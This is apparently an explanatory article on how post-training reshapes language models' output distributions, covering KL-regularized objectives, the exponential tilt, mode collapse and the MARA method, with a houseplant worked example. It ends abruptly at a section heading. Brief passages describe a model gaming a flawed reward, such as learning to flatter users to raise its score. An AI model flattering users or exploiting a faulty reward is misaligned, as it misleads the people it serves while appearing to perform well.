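# How post-training reshapes the output distribution of language models: attractors, collapse and calibration

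## Language models as probability distributions, and what post-training changes

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage in the manner of its training documents. Post-training, which covers all later training, teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems.

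Post-training makes models far more useful, but it has side effects that few developers want. Answers to the same question become more alike, and stock phrases become more common. A model's confidence can stop matching its accuracy, and a model can learn to score well on a faulty scoring rule without doing what the rule's designers wanted. In each case, post-training moves probability from some responses to others. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible responses to a given prompt are called its output distribution.

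### From tokens to whole responses

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. A sampler draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

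Suppose a base model has only four possible answers to the question "Why are my houseplant's leaves turning yellow?" The first word is "Too" with probability 0.80, "Poor" with probability 0.15 and "Spider" with probability 0.05. After "Too", the next word is "much" with probability 0.625 and "little" with probability 0.375. Each remaining word is certain given the words before it. "Too much water" therefore has probability 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50, and "Too little light" has probability 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. "Poor soil" has probability 0.15 and "Spider mites" has probability 0.05.

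Real responses run to hundreds of tokens. Even if each token has probability 0.9, a particular 200-token response has a probability below one in a billion. Nobody can write out such a distribution, so researchers estimate its properties from samples, or from the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of texts.

Two common settings change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. Temperature, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a low temperature favors the most likely tokens and a high one makes the probabilities more even. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least p and discards the rest.

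| Answer | Base | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much water | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.379 | 0.526 |
| Too little light | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Poor soil | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.208 | 0.158 |
| Spider mites | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0 |

The temperature columns treat each answer as a single unit. Actual samplers apply temperature token by token, which gives somewhat different results. At 0.5, the houseplant answers would have probabilities of about 0.71, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.004, because the probabilities of the two answers that begin with "Too" are added together at the first token.

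Raising the temperature normally makes a language model's answers less repetitive, but it can have little effect after post-training. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated web essay, claims that it stops working entirely because the distribution becomes the same at every temperature. (Mode collapse is the concentration of probability on a few kinds of response where many would be acceptable.) Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since temperature has no effect only when all the tokens that can still be sampled are equally likely, or when only one token can be sampled. In practice it can be nearly right. If one token has probability 0.9999 and a single other token has the rest, a temperature of 1.5 still leaves the first with 99.8%.

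### What each kind of training optimizes

A **base model** is trained only on documents. Training raises the probability of each actual next token, which means minimizing the average of −log π over the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a post-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text, while Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

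**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to imitate the responses and not the prompts. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** starts with people comparing two responses to a prompt and picking the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score r, such that the probability of preferring the first response to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The language model then writes its own responses, and training maximizes their average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model's own starting point. A larger regularization strength β keeps the model closer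 to the reference. The ideal solution has a closed form, the exponential tilt, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of comparisons and skips the reward model. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(c)/π_ref(c)] − β log[π(d)/π_ref(d)] )

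and so widens the gap between the two relative to the reference model. As *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out, DPO generates no fresh answers during training, which makes it cheaper than RLHF. The loss depends only on the gap, and Lambert notes that the probability of the chosen response often falls too, just by less than that of the rejected one.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** uses prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests. The model writes several attempts, the program typically gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

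### Measuring spread and distance

Suppose post-training changes the probabilities of the four houseplant answers from 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Three quantities describe this change.

The entropy of a single distribution, H(P) = −Σ P log P, measures how spread out it is. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The base distribution has an entropy of 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.285 + 0.150 = 1.14 nats, and the tuned one has 0.64. Exponentiating the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would be just as spread out, which is 3.1 for the base model and 1.9 for the tuned model.

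KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). In coding terms it is the extra message length one pays for encoding text from P with a code built for Q. The order matters:

- KL(tuned‖base) = 0.376 − 0.104 − 0.053 − 0.016 = 0.20 nats
- KL(base‖tuned) = −0.235 + 0.208 + 0.198 + 0.080 = 0.25 nats

The difference between the two KL directions is small here, but it grows when the tuned model nearly stops giving an answer. If the probability of "Spider mites" falls to one in a million and "Too much water" gains the difference, KL(tuned‖base) rises only to 0.23, while KL(base‖tuned) rises to 0.71 and becomes infinite if the probability reaches zero. The RLHF penalty uses KL(tuned‖base), so dropping a rare answer adds very little to the penalty. Writers often call KL "forward" when the fixed distribution comes first and "reverse" when it comes second.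 According to Lambert's derivation, SFT minimizes forward KL from the distribution behind its examples, and RLHF minimizes reverse KL from its ideal solution.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here ½(0.30 + 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.04) = 0.30. This means that 30% of the probability has moved from some outcomes to others. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

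### Distributions as points, training as a path

People sometimes describe distributions geometrically. With four possible answers, three probabilities determine the fourth, so every distribution is a point in a tetrahedron. Each corner represents certainty in one answer, and the center represents equal probability for all four. Training moves the model from the base model's point to another. We can then measure which answers gained probability (direction), how far the distribution moved (KL or total variation) and how concentrated it ended up (entropy). We can also check whether generated text has attractors, which are patterns it keeps returning to.

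The idea also applies to other neural networks. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compared the predictions of about 150,000 differently built and trained networks and found that, during training, these predictions moved along the same low-dimensional surface. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gave language models practical coordinates by recording the log-probability that each of 1,018 models assigned to the same 10,000 chunks of text and subtracting the averages. The squared distance between two models in these coordinates is roughly proportional to the KL divergence between them.

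*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) used those coordinates to measure 66 pairs of models before and after fine-tuning. The median distance was 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 between two random models of the same type and 2.2 between two of any type. Rounding a model's weights to eight bits to save memory moved it 0.44. The 10,000 chunks come from a general text collection, but post-training targets responses to prompts, where the same model may have changed far more.

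Measured drift depends on the reference distribution as well as on the texts. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) model an SFT run as a sequence of distributions whose fit to the training data never worsens, and an RLVR run as a sequence whose expected reward never falls. They measure drift as KL from a fixed distribution of human language. They prove that drift under SFT has a finite ceiling, since a model that gave human-like text vanishing probability would fit its data badly. RLVR sets no ceiling, because the reward depends on the final answer and the reasoning before it can take any form. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) seem to report the reverse, that reinforcement learning settles on solutions close to the base model while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

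Both results can be true because the theorem describes how far from human language an objective allows a model to end up, while the experiments measure how far training moved the model from its base version. Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to move it in small steps from its current distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that distance from the base model predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier skills, with an R² of 0.96 by Lambert's account. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker correlation of 0.52 across its models and datasets, or an R² of about 0.27. This distance is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but how well it predicts forgetting evidently depends on the setup.

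### Three spaces of measurement

Everything so far concerns the probabilities of responses. Entropy and KL are exactly defined for these probabilities, but both count two wordings of the same idea as different responses.

Other researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They sample several responses to a prompt and average the distances between their embeddings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), with 16 responses per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two fully post-trained versions.

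Embedding results depend on the embedding model and on what is compared. In *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), an extra training step after SFT moved a small vision-language model's output closer to that of Gemini, the model it was imitating, even as the entropy of its answers rose by 12.1%. Similarity to Gemini's output increased from 0.851 to 0.872.

The remaining option is to look inside the model, at its weights or at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), for example, sets out to explain an earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes only a fraction of a model's weights. But weights are a poor proxy for behavior. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Kishino and colleagues found that late in the pretraining of the Pythia models, as the number of steps grew tenfold,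 the squared distance traveled grew about tenfold in weight space but only about 1.6-fold in output space. Some studies therefore report both kinds of change. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures KL from the base model on 269 question-answer pairs and separately counts the weights that barely changed.

### Four changes that people confuse

Discussions of post-training tend to conflate lower entropy, fewer distinct ideas, miscalibration and a shift toward whatever a flawed reward favors. The houseplant question can show how these differ. Suppose the base model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy: half of the owners who ask really have overwatered, 30% have a plant in the dark, and so on.

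*Lower entropy.* Suppose the base model phrases each cause in two equally likely ways ("Too much water" and "Overwatering", for example), and after training it uses only one of them. Entropy drops from 1.84 to 1.14 nats. The model still names each of the four causes as often as before, and its calibration is unchanged.

A model's entropy can rise even as it expresses fewer distinct ideas. If a tuned model blames water every time, in four equally likely wordings, its entropy is 1.39 nats, higher than the 1.14 of the original four answers, but it has only one idea. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had Olmo 3 write stories. A score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

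*Miscalibration.* If post-training swaps the probabilities of "Too much water" and "Spider mites", entropy stays the same and all four causes remain possible outputs, but the model now gives 50% to spider mites, which are the cause only 5% of the time. SFT on the archives of a pest-control forum might produce this change without any reward.

Post-training can shift a model toward a flawed reward. Suppose the reward model gives extra points for flattery, so the model learns to open every answer with "What a lovely plant!" The reward goes up, but the plant's owner is no better informed. The four causes keep the same probabilities, so their entropy and calibration don't change.

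Real training usually mixes these. The tuned distribution of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 has lower entropy than the base model and is overconfident, since it puts 80% on a cause that is right half the time, but it still gives all four ideas some probability. We can't tell from these four numbers whether a flawed reward produced the distribution. A reward model that favors familiar advice could have done so, and so could a set of example answers that mostly mention watering.

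## The distribution that reward training aims for

The exponential tilt is the distribution a model would reach if RLHF worked perfectly. We can derive it in a few lines of algebra and use it to calculate how much variety the model would lose even if nothing went wrong during training.

### Deriving the exponential tilt

For one prompt, RLHF maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

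where the sums run over all possible responses y. The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Let Z be its actual sum, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the exponential tilt, and in terms of it the objective is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

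The first term is the same for every π, so the only way to raise J is to reduce the KL divergence from π to π*. KL is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so J peaks when π equals π*. The KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, while the KL in the last formula measures how far it still is from the target. π is the first argument in both, so maximizing J means minimizing reverse KL to the tilt.

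The formula also implies that a model π scores exactly β KL(π‖π*) below the optimum on the training objective, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out. When β is small, a model can be far from its target and still score almost as well as the optimum.

The tilt is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s for problems with KL penalties. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Dymetman also proves that among all distributions with a given mean reward, the tilt has the least KL from the reference.

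DPO aims at the same distribution. Solving the tilt for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Comparing two responses to the same prompt requires only the difference between their rewards, so β log Z cancels, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds the condition that DPO's assumptions about how people choose between responses must hold.

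Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the tilt is the posterior. Suppose β is 1 and r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the tilt is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Fitting a neural network to such a posterior by minimizing reverse KL is a standard technique called variational inference.

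On this view, post-training has two separate jobs, choosing a target distribution and getting a model to match it, and either can fail while the other succeeds. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that if training only maximizes reward, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. They credited the KL penalty with preventing this collapse and preserving the original model's fluency and diversity.

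### A straight line through the reference model

Return to the houseplant question, with the base model as the reference. Suppose a reward model slightly favors "Poor soil" and gives "Spider mites" a slightly lower score. The targets are:

| Answer | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much water | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.408 | 0.00015 |
| Too little light | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.00009 |
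| Poor soil | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.164 | 0.333 | 0.99976 |
| Spider mites | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The pattern is simpler in logarithms. Taking the log of the tilt, or solving the problem with a Lagrange multiplier as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

The last term is the same for every response, so it drops out if we measure each log-probability relative to that of "Too much water". "Too little light" stays at −0.51 for every β. "Poor soil" starts at −1.20 and rises by 0.1 for each unit of 1/β, and "Spider mites" starts at −2.30 and falls at the same rate. In these coordinates, all the targets lie on a straight line that starts at the reference model. The rewards determine the line's direction, and β determines how far along it the target is. In ordinary probabilities,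 the same path curves through the tetrahedron toward the "Poor soil" corner.

As 1/β increases along the line, the mean reward m rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current tilt. *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof. Each response's probability changes at the rate π*(y)(r(y) − m), and multiplying this by r(y) and summing over all responses gives the variance. In the example, the reference model has a mean reward of 0.81 and a variance of 0.0019, and at β = 1 the mean is 0.8119. Close to the corner, almost every sample earns 0.9, so the variance is nearly zero and the mean barely rises.

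The same result may explain a gap that Korbak and colleagues listed in their account. An earlier RLHF experiment had found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model. Near the start of the line, the gain in reward is about V/β and the KL is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance, so the gain is about √(2V × KL), as the experiment found. This explanation holds only if the trained models stayed near the line and the variance hardly changed.

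A response with zero reference probability stays at zero, because multiplying zero by exp(r/β) gives zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes this point about a method whose target is a tilt of a frozen reference model. The method can preserve or reweight the kinds of output already there, but it can't add new ones. Exact zeros are rare, though, because language models normally give every token some probability. If β is small enough, the tilt can favor a response that the reference model would essentially never write, although training may never find it.

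### The ratio between two responses

Computing Z would require a sum over all possible responses. For comparing two of them we don't need it, since it cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. "Too much water" and "Too little light" keep their ratio of 5 to 3 in every column of the table.

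The effect of a difference in reward depends heavily on β. "Poor soil" starts out 0.3 times as likely as "Too much water" and has a reward 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the higher reward multiplies this ratio by e, about 2.7, and "Poor soil" is still less likely. At β = 0.01, it multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and "Poor soil" becomes about 6,600 times as likely as "Too much water".

Somewhere between these values the two answers are equally likely. Setting the ratio to 1 gives

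β = (r₁ − r₂) / [log π_ref(y₂) − log π_ref(y₁)]

which here is 0.1/1.20, or 0.083. Above that value the more familiar answer is ahead, and below it the better-rewarded one is.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. According to the formula, the favored group should change at β = 0.132. In the simulation, the trained distribution favored the first group at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

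### Is collapse the correct solution?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings the target distribution is already concentrated, so mode collapse is a correct solution to the training problem rather than a fault in the training process. They call a target multimodal if it gives all high-reward responses high probability, and they describe two situations in which the target is not multimodal.

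The first is a small β with rewards that vary. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A gap of 0.01, which could easily be noise in the reward model, still multiplies it by about 22,000. Any systematic preference for familiar wording would be amplified in the same way.

A model that has collapsed completely, so that it always gives the same response y, has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y) from the reference model. For a 200-token response in which each token had probability 0.9, that is 21 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 2.1, which is more than the model could gain if rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.021, so always giving that response scores better than staying at the reference model if its reward is more than 0.021 above the reference model's average.

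The second situation is RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns a reward of exactly 1. Suppose a checker accepts both "Too much water" and "Spider mites", and the reference model gives the first answer 10 times the probability of the second. The target distribution keeps that ratio at every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't make the rarer correct answer more likely relative to the common one.

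The first case shows that the KL penalty can fail to protect variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a formal corollary to the contrary. If the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum, and therefore the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution." The premise is right, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. At β = 0.01 the target gives "Spider mites" a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so asking about yellow leaves a hundred million times would probably never produce that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better account, in which maximizing expected reward pushes the model toward collapse, while the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

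The second case is weaker, and "collapse" is a strong word for it, because preserving a lopsided ratio isn't the same as losing variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution approaches a "filtered model" as β goes to zero. This is the distribution one would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer. If the base model produced correct answers in many ways, about equally often, the filtered model does too. The objective can fairly be criticized for failing to correct an imbalance that already existed.

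With rewards of 0 and 1, there is also little reason to make β tiny. The ratio formula implies that the log-odds of a correct answer under the target equal the base model's log-odds plus 1/β. If the base model is right 20% of the time, the target is right 95% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.9% at β = 0.12. Dymetman suggests specifying the desired accuracy instead of β, since accuracy is easier to interpret.

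### Turning the penalty around

Reverse KL is often called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". These labels come from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. If the target has two peaks and the model can only produce a single bell curve, minimizing reverse KL usually puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this difference disappears once the model is flexible enough to match the target, because both divergences are zero exactly when the model equals the target.

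An obvious idea is to penalize KL(π_ref‖π) in place of KL(π‖π_ref), so that dropping something the reference model does becomes expensive. This changes the target itself. Leaving out a constant, the new objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y)

Giving a response slightly more probability raises this by r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) per unit of probability. At the optimum the gain has to be the same for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would help. Calling the common value Λ and solving for π gives

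π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ must be larger than the highest reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to 1. This derivation assumes that no response outside the reference model's range has a higher reward than those inside it. If one does, the optimum can give it positive probability, which the exponential tilt never does.

Equal rewards give equal denominators, so two equally good responses keep their old ratio here too. When rewards are unequal, probability still concentrates on the best response as β shrinks. At β = 0.01 the houseplant probabilities are 0.049 for water, 0.030 for light, 0.919 for soil and 0.0025 for mites, and at β = 0.001 "Poor soil" has over 99%. So this penalty doesn't guarantee coverage of all the good answers either.

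The concentration is much gentler, though. A response whose reward is Δ below the best keeps at least a fraction β/(β + Δ) of its reference probability, whereas under the usual penalty its odds relative to the best response shrink exponentially as 1/β grows. At β = 0.01, "Too much water" has a probability of about 5%, compared with 0.015% under the usual penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) may therefore be partly right when it calls the divergence a neglected key to diversity collapse and says the field has hardly examined the alternatives to reverse KL.

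GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, training with the forward penalty isn't the same as minimizing forward KL to any fixed target. Minimizing forward KL to the exponential tilt would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from the tilt, which are generally too hard to obtain. Sampling many responses and fine-tuning on the high-scoring ones approximates this.

In a simplified model from Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, forward and reverse KL do the opposite of what their usual labels, "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking," suggest. The model has an old behavior and a new one, and training can shift weight between them. Minimizing forward KL on data from the new behavior alone drives the old one's weight to zero, while minimizing reverse KL to a target that contains both keeps both. The old behavior survives in the second case because the target includes it, and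 forward KL can't make up for its absence from the target.

### Changing the reward to change the target

If the target is the problem, one can design a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by adjusting the rewards of good responses so that they all end up equally likely. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), and it adds only a few lines to an ordinary training loop:

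1. Sample a batch of responses and score them as usual.
2. Pick a threshold for what counts as good. With a checker it can be a constant, and with a reward model it can be a high percentile of the batch.
3. Among the good responses, find the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, z.
4. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.
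5. Update the model with the new rewards.

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the checker accepts both "Too much water" and "Spider mites". "Too much water" is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. "Spider mites" is ten times less likely under the reference model, so its reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × log 10 = 1.23. In the tilt, the extra 0.23 multiplies its weight by ten, which makes the two answers equally likely. At β = 0.001, the bonus would be only 0.0023. Such a small bonus is enough because the tilt is sensitive to tiny reward differences, which is also why the ordinary target is concentrated.

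In the clearest test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs across a range of β values ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs learned to produce both about equally often in the right format.

The second experiment used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations. It then sampled ten responses to each prompt in a separate set and scored them with a different reward model. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

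| Training | Reward on test prompts | Variety of word sequences | Average distance in meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The gains in reward and in variety of wording are encouraging, but the evidence for more varied ideas is weaker. The average distance in meaning was lower than the starting model's under every method, including MARA. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so on that measure the reverse-KL version is hard to distinguish from GRPO and RLOO, and only the forward-KL version shows a difference that is probably real.

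The third experiment used a chemical language model, which writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined simulated binding to a protein, drug-likeness and whether a chemist could plausibly make the molecule. Each run was limited to 10,000 reward evaluations. In the main comparison, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique molecules above a reward of 0.80 on one task, against 6,569 for REINVENT, an established method. Above 0.85, the numbers were 1,796 and 1,614, with a standard deviation of about 400 for REINVENT over its five runs. Across two tasks, two thresholds and three values of a tuning parameter, MARA had the higher average yield in nine of twelve comparisons. Measures of structural variety were about the same for both methods. This is a modest improvement in efficiency, and it provides little evidence about variety beyond the number of different molecules.

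MARA's target also has limits. It makes all good responses equally likely, and two wordings of the same idea count as two responses, so an idea with a thousand acceptable wordings would get a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that the method amounts to weakening the KL penalty for high-reward responses. This is harmless with a reliable checker, but if the reward has errors, it weakens the penalty where a wrongly high score does the most damage.

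Other proposals also change the target distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, which makes the outcome probabilities proportional to reward. *SAGE* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and reshapes the reference distribution in the penalty, using quantities such as the model's entropy.

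### From the target to the trained model

All of this describes the optimum, and a trained model may be more or less concentrated than that. The final version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), attributes collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". Their own experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 suggests that the objective is only part of the cause. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the runs that gave only one answer were much more concentrated than the target. Most of them settled on "1", which the base model favored, but apparently some settled on "2", which a target that favors "1" can't explain.

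*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures concentration by the chance that two samples are identical. It divides the difference between a trained model and the desired distribution into a part due to the target and a part due to imperfect training. The part due to the target can be negative. In the houseplant example, the chance of two identical answers is 36.5% for the reference model, 33.7% for the target at β = 0.1 and over 99.9% at β = 0.01. A mild tilt toward a less common answer makes the distribution more even, but a stronger tilt concentrates it.

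Training can overshoot the target partly because the penalty for doing so can be very small. Suppose two correct answers are equally likely under the target and β is 0.001. A model that drops one and always gives the other loses 0.001 × log 2, or about 0.0007, the same as if it got one answer in 1,400 wrong.

Dymetman argues that the limits of real networks turn this into a systematic push toward collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues' point about flexible models assumes that the network can match its target exactly. If it can't, the result depends on which of the distributions it can represent scores best. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in an example with five outputs, three of them correct. One candidate is right 93% of the time and is very close to the filtered model, with a total variation distance of 0.07. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a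 single output, at a distance of 0.54. Once β falls below about 0.064, the concentrated candidate scores higher. As a remedy, Dymetman prefers minimizing forward KL from the filtered model, which penalizes a model for leaving out correct answers. Reverse KL to the filtered model is unusable as an objective because it is infinite for any model that ever gives a wrong answer.

Training can also stop well short of the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading describes where training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. In one comparison, runs with the penalty scored higher on the reward used in training than runs without it at the same KL, but no higher on the true reward. For a run that ends early, the length of training may matter more than the very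 large ratios that a tiny β implies.

In RLVR recipes that drop the penalty, β is zero and the target is no longer unique, because every distribution over correct answers earns the maximum reward. A model that always gives the same correct solution scores the same as one that gives fifty different correct solutions, and which one training produces depends entirely on how the updates proceed.

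## How training approaches that distribution, and what happens to reasoning

When a question has only a few possible answers, we can calculate exactly how reward training changes their probabilities. Ordinary updates favor answers that are already common, even over rarer ones that earn the same reward. This helps explain why trained models can give a narrower range of answers than their target distributions. It also bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning ability or only makes them more consistent.

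### The gradient for a few answers

Give each answer an adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function, which is the last step in a language model, turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

If we raise zᵢ slightly, pᵢ grows at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pₖ shrinks at the rate pᵢpₖ. The mean reward J = Σ pₖrₖ therefore changes at the rate

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σ pₖrₖ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

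The difference Aᵢ = rᵢ − J is the answer's advantage, meaning how much better it scores than the model's average. The factor pᵢ appears because the model produces common answers more often, so training adjusts them more often. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is just the difference between their logits, so with small steps

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

Suppose a checker accepts "Too much water" and "Too little light" and rejects the other two houseplant answers. The mean reward is 0.80, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.20. Each answer's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for "Too much water" and 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 for "Too little light". We can calculate the exact path of the logits because exp(−z), where z is an answer's logit, falls at the same rate for all equally rewarded answers.

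| Accuracy | Too much water | Too little light | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.26 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 0.14 | 6.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 25 |

The KL-regularized target keeps the ratio at 1.7 for any β. The KL penalty pulls training back toward that ratio by acting like an extra reward of −β log(p/p_ref). But with β = 0.001, once the ratio has drifted to 6, the penalty gives "Too little light" a reward advantage of only 0.0013, which is too small to stop the drift. Exact updates would eventually return to the target, but a real run may well end before then.

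*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves the formula for the log ratio, but its conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or algorithm is too strong. If all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the exact gradient, so the drift can occur only if at least one answer earns less than the others. The theorem also covers only the expected-reward objective, which a KL penalty changes.

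The algorithm matters too. The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the way softmax turns logits into probabilities, changes each logit in proportion to Aᵢ alone, so the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers stays constant throughout training. In the paper's abstract, log ratios change linearly with the difference in reward, which fits this variant better than the ordinary gradient in the theorem.

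### Small groups of samples

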